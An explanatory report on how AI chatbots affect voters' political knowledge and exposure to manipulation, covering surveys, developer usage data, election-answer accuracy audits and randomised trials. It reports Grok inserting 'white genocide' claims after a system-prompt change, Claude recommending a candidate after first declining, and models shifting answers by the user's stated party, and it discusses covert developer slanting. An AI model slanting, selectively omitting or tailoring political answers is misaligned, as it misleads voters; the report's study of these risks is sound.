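# How AI chatbots affect what voters know and how easily they can be manipulated

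## How voters use chatbots, and what it means to be informed or manipulated

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People use them mostly for work, schoolwork and everyday tasks, but voters also ask them about candidates, policies and voting rules. Some voters photograph their ballots and ask for help filling them in.

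A search engine lists pages from different publishers for the reader to choose from, while a chatbot gives one fluent answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes the resulting worry that voters who switch from search to chatbots could end up with a narrower or less reliable view of current affairs.

Much of that worry concerns false answers, but a chatbot can also mislead with true ones by including some facts and omitting others. The company that trains the chatbot (its developer) controls much of this selection. It is therefore unclear how well accurate answers protect voters from manipulation, even when rival developers' chatbots all give the same answers.

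### How a chatbot produces a political answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, which builds text piece by piece by estimating what should come next. The developer first trains the model on a very large collection of text, from which it learns a good deal about parties, past elections and policy debates. The developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which determines whether the chatbot lays out both sides, names a candidate or declines to answer. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic trains Claude for "political even-handedness", and that the company publicised this work while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". Even-handedness also involves a choice by the developer, who has to decide which viewpoints count as the competing ones.

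A model's training data ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. A chatbot can give information about a candidate who entered the race later only if it searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds. Chatbots do not always search, so Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, each in three versions, to test whether the questions would trigger a search.

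When a chatbot searches the web, the publishers of the pages it finds have some influence over its answers. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* that current chatbots probably favour candidates who are vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. The developer can regain some of that influence by choosing the source. Anthropic arranged for the nonprofit Democracy Works to supply information from state and local offices for questions about polling places and identification, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026).

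The developer can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually doesn't see. Retraining a model is slow and expensive, but a new system prompt takes minutes to write and can reach every user at once. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer millions of users by changing its system prompt or its training. For their field experiment, they built a chatbot platform on which they could alter the system prompt, the home screen's suggested questions and the retrieval of information, all of which a commercial developer also controls.

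Users also shape the answers they get. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed a ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Claude declined at first, but recommended a candidate for mayor after Taylor asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options.

### How many voters ask

The most detailed account of chatbot use in a single election comes from Britain, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024, the researchers surveyed 2,499 eligible voters and weighted the answers to match the census. Among chatbot users, 32% had used one before the election to research current affairs and political issues. The researchers estimate that this is up to 13% of eligible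 voters.

When the researchers asked in the same survey which sources people had relied on for political information over the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television, 36% for social media and 29% for internet search. Someone who once asked ChatGPT to explain a tax policy may well not think of it as a source of political information, which would explain the gap between this figure and the 13%. The 13% is best treated as an upper limit, and "about one in ten" is probably as precise as the survey allows.

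Luettgau and colleagues found that 87% of these users rated the chatbots accurate, 89% rated them useful and 62% considered them politically neutral. Those who did see a bias disagreed about its direction, with no statistically clear majority for left or right. Sixty percent felt no influence on their voting intentions, and most of the rest said the chatbot had encouraged them to vote. These are all users' perceptions, and people who consult a chatbot about things they don't already know are poorly placed to judge its answers. An answer that leaves out one side of an argument can look complete to someone who has never heard that side. The 87% figure is evidence of trust, which matters because people are less likely to check an answer they trust.

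*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Far fewer use them to find information about elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% were doing so for the 2026 midterms, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults on 12–18 October, about three weeks before the vote.

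*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, gives the details of that survey. The 8% of adults who use chatbots this way make up 15% of all chatbot users. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of those who asked chatbots about elections, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% is about 3% of all adults, but this is a rough estimate because only 427 respondents used chatbots for election information, and the margin of error for that group was plus or minus 5.7 percentage points.

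Estimates of how many people use chatbots for news or politics vary widely with the wording of the question. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, an April 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, found that roughly 56% never use chatbots to learn about politics, so about 44% do at least occasionally. An earlier Pew Research Center survey found that 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely. Far more people will say yes to a question about any political use, however rare, than to one about this year's election.

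### What the developers' own records add

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, whereas developers can count actual conversations. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude, which EconoTimes dates to 21–27 September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined, and about 0.51% concerned elections or voting specifically. Requests for a recommendation on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or at most about 25 conversations. EconoTimes notes that 0.01% is the upper end of the range that Anthropic considered statistically plausible. Anthropic's analysis tool produces these counts by having Claude read each sampled conversation and answer a fixed list of questions about it.

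Those shares rose steeply as the vote approached. On Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, around ten times the September share. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But in judicial races and on ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters have little other information about these contests against which to check a slanted answer.

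*Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis by the research group Free Systems, found a similar pattern in Claude data from April and May 2026, using figures that Anthropic publishes by topic and by state. Politics and public record accounted for about half a percent of US conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics, about as common as home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth an analysis or summary, and only 3% advice or a recommendation. The half percent is close to Anthropic's 0.51% by coincidence, because Free Systems counted conversations mainly about politics or public records, while Anthropic's figure covers only elections and voting.

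Free Systems also measured how much elections increase political use of chatbots. In the eight states with enough data that held primaries in May, the political share of chatbot use rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely moved in 22 states with later primaries. The group attributes an increase of about 20% to the primaries. Only two of the 210 topics it checked grew more than politics in the May-primary states.

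These are shares of conversations, not of voters. Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot during a campaign. If 150 of them ask about the election in one conversation each, only 0.15% of the conversations involve the election, but 15% of the users have asked about it. The same 0.15% could come from three people who each ask about it in 50 conversations. The share of conversations is the same in both cases, but only the first would matter much to an election.

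This partly explains the gap between Pew's 3% of adults who wanted suggestions on how to choose and Anthropic's 0.01% of conversations. The categories also differ. A classifier might count Taylor's request for links to progressive groups as a request for information, though it ended in a recommendation. Claude's users are also not representative of the electorate. The surveys are the better guide to how many voters chatbots can reach, while the conversation records are better evidence of what people ask and when.

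### Knowledge, attitude and vote choice

A chatbot's answer can change what voters believe, what they favour and how they vote. Studies of chatbots usually measure one or two of these, and journalists tend to report a change in any one as a change in all three.

Political knowledge means holding true beliefs about politics and rejecting false ones, and questions with checkable answers can test it. In the randomised trials that accompanied their UK survey, Luettgau and colleagues asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with true and false statements. An attitude is how far a person supports a policy, party or candidate. Facts influence attitudes but don't determine them, so two people can agree on what a carbon tax would cost and disagree about whether to have one. Vote choice is how a person votes, and it also depends on things other than attitudes, such as party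 loyalty, who else is standing and whether the person votes at all.

Taylor's ballot shows how a chatbot can affect a person's vote without changing their opinion of the candidates. Taylor wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two places in the open primary for mayor, and was torn about how to do it. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. A voter could follow that advice without thinking any better of Bass or any worse of Raman, and a study of attitudes would record no effect. The opposite is probably more common, where a loyal partisan warms slightly to an opponent's housing policy but votes as before.

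### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a proposed rent cap, and the evidence shows that such caps help current tenants but discourage new building. A chatbot that reports both effects informs the voter. A chatbot that says it will argue for the cap, and then does, is openly persuading the voter, who can discount what it says as people do with a campaign leaflet. Now suppose the developer has secretly instructed the chatbot to favour the cap, and it reports only the benefit to tenants. Everything it says is true, and the voter has no reason to discount any of it.

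That last case is manipulation, which here means influencing a person by giving them a picture they would not accept as fair if they saw how it was made. It can happen without a false statement. It can also happen without intent, because a chatbot can learn to lean consistently towards one side from training that nobody designed to have that effect. Some people would reserve the word for deliberate acts, and a deliberate slant is easier to aim, but the voter's picture is equally lopsided either way.

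One-sidedness alone does not make an answer manipulative, either. Taylor asked for progressive sources and got them, and so would have little reason to object on learning how Claude put the answer together. The same list of links would fail the test if a hidden instruction had led Claude to give it to someone who asked for a neutral overview.

This definition is hard to apply because it depends on what a person would accept, which differs from voter to voter. Experiments rarely measure this, and instead measure how far people's views moved. The size of that change cannot show whether the means were fair, because good arguments made openly may change views a lot and a concealed trick may change them only a little.

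### Reading the results

In a hypothetical experiment on the rent cap, researchers recruit 2,000 people and ask each to rate their support from 0 to 100. They randomly assign half to a chatbot that argues for the cap and the other half, the control group, to a chatbot that talks about gardening. Both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards, the first group averages 58 and the control group 52. The control group's support rose 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps because the news that week was full of rent increases, so the persuasive effect is 6 points rather than 8. In the Free Systems analysis, the 22 states with later primaries served as the control group, although states were grouped by primary date rather than at random.

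Researchers often call points on a 0 to 100 scale percentage points. An effect of 6 on such a scale is an average shift. Everyone may have moved by 6 points, or a tenth of the group by 60, so it does not mean that 6 voters in 100 changed sides. To measure an effect on votes, researchers need a yes-or-no question. If 48% of the control group and 55% of the persuaded group would vote for the cap, the effect is 7 percentage points. Percentage points also differ from percent. When the political share of conversations in the May-primary states went from 0.4% to 0.5%, it rose by 0.1 percentage points, or 25%.

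Studies use scales of different lengths, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation on the rent cap is 30 points, an effect of 6 points is 6 divided by 30, or 0.2 standard deviations. Careful researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. An interval from 4 to 8 points would make it fairly certain that there is some effect, but one from −1 to 13 includes zero, so there might be none.

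The choice of unit can change how large a result sounds. Velez and colleagues report that one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When they recast one of the questions as a ballot proposal and counted neutral answers as votes against, the same conversation moved support by 21 percentage points. The second result sounds larger because a small shift from "neutral" to "somewhat in favour" is enough to turn a no into a yes.

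## How accurate chatbots' election answers are, and how far they agree

Researchers audit chatbots' election answers by asking one or more chatbots a fixed list of questions and scoring the answers, usually against official sources, without studying voters. Published error rates range from zero to more than half. Some of that variation is due to chatbots improving over the years, but much of it comes from differences in how the audits were designed.

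The AI Democracy Projects (2024), a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, ran an early audit. In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models, including GPT-4 and the Claude and Gemini models of the time. They judged just over half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, none of the five models correctly answered that Texas bars voters from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls. Those models are long out of date, so these figures don't describe the chatbots voters use today.

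### How an audit's design changes its error rate

Some election questions are harder to answer than others. Thousands of web pages give the date of the general election, while a rule on correcting a ballot signature may have changed last year and appear on only a few. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, focused on hard cases. The researchers picked ten US states partly because election rules there had recently changed or were in dispute. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions built on false or misleading claims. In June 2026 they put all the questions to six models in English and Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers. They warn that the results describe these higher-risk settings, not the typical state.

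The auditor also has to choose which version of each chatbot to test, because one brand name covers several models. De la Fuente and colleagues tested the free default models, which most voters would use. They reached five of the six through a programming interface (API), which lets software send questions automatically but may lack the system prompt, filters and election notices that the developer adds to its app. According to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), when a user of Claude's app asks about elections, the app shows a banner pointing to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. An audit that scores only the text of the answers would not count this banner. Meta offered no similar API, so the Institute's analysts typed their questions into its chatbot by hand, and Meta's results are not strictly comparable with the others.

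Web search makes a large difference. De la Fuente and colleagues turned it on for every model, but the models did not always use it. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, compared with about 63% of all answers to the ordinary questions. Models may skip the search more often on some kinds of question than others, so the lack of a search may not explain the whole gap.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the answers are scored. For ordinary questions in the same audit, an AI model compared each answer with a reference answer that the researchers had compiled from official sources, and seven analysts made the final judgement. They marked an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. By that standard, 29% of the 900 English answers fell short, but the share is 12% if only outdated and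 inaccurate answers count.

Chatbots' failure rate can be much higher when answers are judged on more than factual accuracy. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer with every fact right could still fail because a judge disliked its sources. The judges were experts, according to Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of them. Experts are more likely to disagree about bias than about a registration deadline.

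In a Washington Post test of 3,000 chatbot voter guides, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes this as "a nearly 48-percent error rate", although these were missing answers rather than wrong ones. When the chatbots did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so they gave the wrong district in about 11% of all attempts and the right one in about 41%. The wrong answers are more worrying than the missing ones, because a voter who gets no district knows to look elsewhere. The test also found serious mistakes, including a guide for Missouri that listed a Senate race that was not taking place. Most of the false voting information came from AI-generated websites.

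### Easy facts, partial lists and changed rules

Leading chatbots now make few errors on the simplest voting questions. In September and October 2025, States United, a nonprofit, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries how to register to vote in six states and when those states would hold their primary and general elections. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it asked a wider set of questions about three of those states and found no errors in 402 responses.

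The two rounds used different questions, so the fall to zero is not a reliable measure of improvement. Many of Google's second-round responses were also just lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT answered in prose, so its lack of errors is better evidence.

The answers were often incomplete, though. When States United asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 44.4%. Many of these omissions were in answers about Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and filing was still open. Every written answer about that race missed someone. Thania Sanchez of States United said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that a chatbot may name the Republican and the Democrat but omit the third-party candidates, leaving the voter to think only two people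 are running.

States United also counted 3,481 links in the answers, of which 41.5% led to state or local government sites, 23.6% to nonprofits it considered trustworthy, 15% to news outlets and 12.3% to Wikipedia. Wikipedia links were most common in answers about candidates, and ChatGPT's answers about governor's races averaged 5.6 each. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 39.4% of its answers. That share rose to 88.2% for the question about the nearest polling place, because a chatbot without the voter's address can do little except point to the official lookup tool. States United treats this referral as the most important measure of usefulness. Voters need it less when the chatbot gives them the right information, but it protects them when the answer is wrong.

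Chatbots do worse on harder questions, and the gaps between them widen. In the June audit, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary English questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The figure was 66% for Grok 4.3, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Many errors came from using information about earlier elections. DeepSeek described the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 cases, and Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November. Some models suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot, which is a crime in some states.

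The wording of a question also affected whether a model mentioned a fact it could supply. Utah's mail ballots ask for four digits of an identification number, but election officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the four digits and only four of those explained the signature check, so voters who didn't already know about the rule were unlikely to get the full answer.

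The largest audit of chatbots' answers about the midterms tested seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The consultancy Dewey Digital carried out the research, taking its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what people type. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all topics, including candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim.

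Accuracy in this audit depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%, half the overall figure. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic described its strengthened election safeguards on 14 October, so some of Claude's answers may predate the changes. But Claude also trailed ChatGPT by 25 points in the June audit, which used different questions and a different scoring method, so the gap is probably not specific to one study.

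The audits tested different questions and chatbots, so the rise from zero errors in February to about 12% in June and 14% in October does not mean that chatbots got worse. In February, States United asked about basic facts in three states. The June audit targeted rules that had recently changed, and the October audit included weaker chatbots. Together, the audits suggest that a voter can rely on the best chatbots for a date or a registration procedure, but should check anything conditional, local or new.

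### How chatbots report party positions

A chatbot can get a party's stance right and still misstate how firm it is, so policy questions are harder to score than questions about deadlines. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, built a test for this around the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands. They used Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, questionnaires that match voters' policy views to parties' stated positions. For each policy statement, these tools record whether a party agrees, disagrees or is neutral, along with the party's reasons. The researchers gave a model those reasons in a short passage and asked it for the party's position. They supplied the evidence so that they could test how a model handles it separately from how well the model searches.

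They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese model Qwen3.6 Flash, and scored each answer on three traits:

- Faithfulness means representing the passage accurately, without inventing or dropping anything important.
- Impartiality means neither praising nor condemning the position, and neither adding charged language nor toning down the party's own.
- Epistemic calibration means sounding as certain as the evidence allows, and telling the reader when the evidence is missing or unclear.

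Three smaller AI models judged each answer on yes-or-no questions, such as whether it added unsupported claims, and the majority decided. Each trait's score is the share of checks passed, and the overall score for one kind of evidence is the average of the three trait scores. A model that passed 90% of the checks on faithfulness, 100% on impartiality and 50% on calibration would score 80%.

The researchers then altered the evidence in five ways. The table shows what a model would receive in each case, using an invented party that supports a rent cap as the example, and gives the three models' average score on the German material.

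| Evidence | What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A passage saying that the party supports the cap | 97% |
| Noisy | The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of 97% |
| Counterfactual | A passage saying that the party opposes the cap | Within 1 point of 97% |
| Absent | No passage on the cap | 86% |
| Vague | A passage saying only that the party wants fair rents | 85% |
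| Contradictory | One passage for the cap and one against it | 80% |

Impartiality stayed close to its 98% average almost throughout, so the overall score of 80% when the passages conflicted implies that faithfulness and calibration averaged only about 71%. On the German material, GPT and Qwen often picked the first passage and reported it as the party's position. Claude referred to both passages without fully covering either. When the evidence was vague, the models made its limits clear in only 61% of cases, and otherwise tended to read a definite position into it. Voters most need a warning when models do this, because the answer sounds as confident as one based on clear evidence.

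When given no passage, GPT declined to state a position every time and got a perfect score. Claude and Qwen usually admitted that the evidence was missing but then often answered from memory, which lowered their scores to 83% and 74%. Peters and colleagues penalise even correct answers from memory because parties change their positions after a model's training ends, and voters can't tell from the answer whether it is still correct. Still, 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position, and many voters would prefer a correct answer from memory to none.

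The high score for counterfactual evidence reflects how faithfully a model reported a false position. The researchers had replaced a party's position with that of an ideologically distant opponent. If a chatbot retrieved a fabricated web page, the same behaviour would pass the fabrication on to the voter.

The researchers ranked the models by the geometric mean of their scores for all kinds of evidence, which is lower than the ordinary average when scores are uneven. For example, scores of 100% and 60% have an ordinary average of 80% but a geometric mean of about 77%. Claude scored 91.8%, GPT 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%. The models ranked in the same order on the Dutch material, with somewhat higher scores.

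Differences between parties were small when the evidence was clear, with scores for German parties between 94% and 99%, but grew when the evidence was unclear. With no evidence, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its score for the others, mainly because it kept answering from memory. All three models also tended to soften party rhetoric, and how much they softened it varied most for Die Linke and the right-wing AfD. When the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's score on this measure improved more than any other party's, which suggests that the name partly influenced the models' answers. A voter who relies on such answers would find the parties more alike in tone than they are.

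The evidence on softening is the weakest part of the study, because the AI judges disagreed about it more than about any other aspect of impartiality, and no humans checked their verdicts. The chatbots would probably also score lower overall in practice, because real searches can return evidence that is vague, contradictory and noisy all at once. Peters and colleagues cite earlier evaluations of chatbots and voting tools that found deviations of 25–54% from parties' official positions.

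### Changes over time and between users

An audit's results may not hold after the chatbot changes. On about 2 February 2026, midway through the second round of the States United study, Google began to replace its written answers to election questions with lists of links. The average response fell from about 225 words to nine, while the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. The share of responses that States United counted as mentioning the state's election site fell from 55.6% to zero. This overstates the loss, because the count was based on recommendations in the text, and the lists still included an average of 1.6 links to state government sites. When the researchers asked Google's AI why the answers had changed, it mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. Its answer is weak evidence, because a chatbot has no dependable knowledge of its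 developer's motives.

The most thorough record of such changes is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), for which Cen, Ilyas and colleagues questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions with 22 variations of each, for a total of 12,606. Some variations added a detail about the user ("I am a Democrat") or an instruction to explain the reasoning. Campaign events should not have affected the answers to some of the questions, so if a model's answers to those changed, the model itself had probably changed.

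The researchers converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and tracked how much these changed. They found gradual drift and sudden shifts. Most changes were mild, but they persisted across many questions. Some coincided with updates that developers had announced, and others had no known cause. A voter who asked the same question in August and October could therefore have received different answers without being told that the chatbot had changed. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring so that the public and policymakers can understand, and have a say in, how these systems affect politics.

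Answers about the candidates' characters also changed. The models most often linked Donald Trump with words such as "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". Fortune reported that after Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". Harris gained on some of the adjectives where Biden fell, including "charismatic" and "strategic", while Trump gained on "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers do not claim that the change of candidate caused these shifts.

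Cen and colleagues also found that models gave inconsistent answers. Many refused to predict the winner, so the researchers calculated an implied prediction from the models' answers to questions about exit polls. In a simplified example, suppose a model estimates that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 42% of all voters will name health care as their main issue. If Harris's share of the vote is h, then 60h + 20(1 − h) = 42, which gives h = 0.55 and a Harris win. The same model's answers to different exit-poll questions sometimes implied a Harris win and sometimes a Trump win, so a single answer should not be taken as evidence of a settled belief about the election.

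Two people who ask the same question on the same day may also get different answers. All the models in the 2024 study changed their answers to some degree when the user mentioned a party or an ethnic group. In the researchers' initial analysis, Gemini models changed most, followed by Claude and then GPT models. The effect was largest for questions about the candidates, campaign events and the importance of the election. Real users rarely introduce themselves this way, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have the same information. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are leading a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how answers vary between users. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the team thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, though Berinsky thinks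 voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

States United tried to measure how a user's browsing history affects answers by asking its questions from a Google account that had often been used to visit sites casting doubt on elections. Google had changed the format by then, so all 79 responses were links without written answers. The mix of sources looked similar to what a user without a browsing history got, but the test could not show whether written answers would have differed.

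The best-measured difference in accuracy between users is by language. In the June audit, the share of accurate and complete answers to ordinary questions fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. Omissions caused about 64% of the decline. When the researchers asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail in a given state, 42% of the answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

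### Where rival chatbots agree

Two chatbots' accuracy scores limit how often they can agree on an accurate and complete answer. On the 150 ordinary English questions in the June audit, GPT-5.5 failed to give such an answer to 11% and Gemini to 16%. The share of questions that both answered accurately and completely must therefore be between 73%, if they never failed on the same question, and 84%, if Gemini also failed on every question that GPT-5.5 did. For Grok and Claude Sonnet, the same calculation gives a range of 30% to 64%. A voter who compares two of the weaker chatbots may therefore get accurate and complete answers from both on fewer than half of the questions.

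Chatbots can also agree on a wrong answer. Arizona gives voters five calendar days after the 2026 election to correct a mismatched ballot signature, but every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. All six models gave outdated information, in at least one language, about whether Pennsylvania can reject a mail ballot over a missing or incorrect date. No model exceeded 70% accuracy in Arizona, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that all the models had trouble finding up-to-date information. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. Some models there could find correct answers that others missed, so checking a second chatbot would have been more useful than in Arizona.

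Agreement was strongest on familiar false claims. The six models refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims researchers gave them in English, and endorsed only four out of 300. Muse Spark hedged in 22% of cases and Gemini in 18%, more than the other models. The models did best on specific allegations of past election fraud, which journalists have checked many times. But only Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Chatbots may do even worse on newer claims. In August 2025, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

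Peters and colleagues tested three models on party positions and found that they behaved much alike when the evidence was clear. When it was missing, GPT declined to answer, while Claude and Qwen often answered anyway. Models also differ in how often they answer questions that call for a judgement about a candidate. Cen and colleagues found that GPT models refused most often to compare candidates' characters and Gemini models least often, with Claude models in between. Developers' policies on when to answer therefore make models disagree even where they have learned much the same facts.

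Chatbots can reach the same answer from different sources. In the June audit, government sites supplied 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on ordinary voting questions but only 38% of Gemini's, though these were the two most accurate models. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models and found that different providers' models cited distinct news sources. But the subject of a question can shift sources in the same direction across chatbots. When Dewey Digital's researchers asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4% of citations and local news rose to 31%. Different chatbots can also repeat the same falsehood. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reported that a firm's fabricated polls appeared in AI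 answers about 15 midterm races.

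## What people learn about politics from a chatbot

A chatbot's answer, right or wrong, affects what a voter knows only if the voter takes it in and believes it. Randomised trials can measure this, but audits cannot because they do not involve voters. In a typical trial, some people research a political topic with a chatbot while others use something else, and then everyone answers factual questions.

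Many voters who use a chatbot to learn about politics would otherwise search the internet, and on average people end up about equally well informed either way. The most likely reason is that people tend to believe what a chatbot tells them, and most of what ordinary chatbots say about well-known political topics is true. When researchers tested chatbots that made mistakes or were told to argue for something false, people's beliefs became less accurate.

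### Chatbots against search in the UK trials

Luettgau and colleagues ran trials with 2,858 people alongside their UK survey. In the first, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half of them false, on a seven-point scale. The statements covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. The researchers took the true ones from reports by think tanks with differing political leanings, so that the facts would not all suit one side.

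Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Some used a search engine, and the others used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral. The two topics each person did not research served as a control.

The researchers measured learning by the gap between people's agreement with true statements and their agreement with false ones. The average gap in the trial was about one point, as when someone averages 5 on the true statements and 4 on the false ones. Doing research widened the gap by roughly 0.4 points, as if that person's averages had moved to 5.2 and 3.8. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where the one-point gap corresponds to 0.67, the estimated increase was 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.32.

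The difference between chatbot and search was only 0.02 on the same scale, and the pattern held for each of the three model families. Chatbot users were also a little quicker, averaging 17.9 minutes on the two research tasks, compared with 19.8 minutes for people who searched. Luettgau and colleagues put the time saved at 6–10%.

### How close to equal the two were

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increase political knowledge as effectively as search. This is a stronger claim than finding no difference, because a small or noisy trial can easily miss a difference that exists.

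Researchers who want to claim that two groups learned about the same amount can use a test of practical equivalence. Before they see the results, they decide the largest difference they would consider negligible. Afterwards, they check whether all the plausible values of the true difference fall within that limit. Suppose a chatbot group and a search group take a quiz marked out of 100, and the limit is 2 points in either direction. If the plausible values run from −1 to 1, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. If they run from −6 to 7, the true difference could be zero, but it could also be 6 points, and the researchers need a larger trial.

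The UK trial is closer to the second case. The researchers set the equivalence limits at −0.05 and 0.05, but the plausible values for the difference between the groups ran from −0.09 to 0.13. They count this as evidence of equivalence because the range contains both limits, but the test requires the whole range to fall within them. Chatbot users could have done worse than searchers by about a third of the average gain from research, or better by half of that gain.

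A second check supports the claim better. A statistical model that ignored which tool people had used fitted the ratings as well as one that included it. The best estimate is still that chatbots and search did equally well. A large difference is unlikely, but a modest one is possible in either direction.

### Researching moved opinions as well

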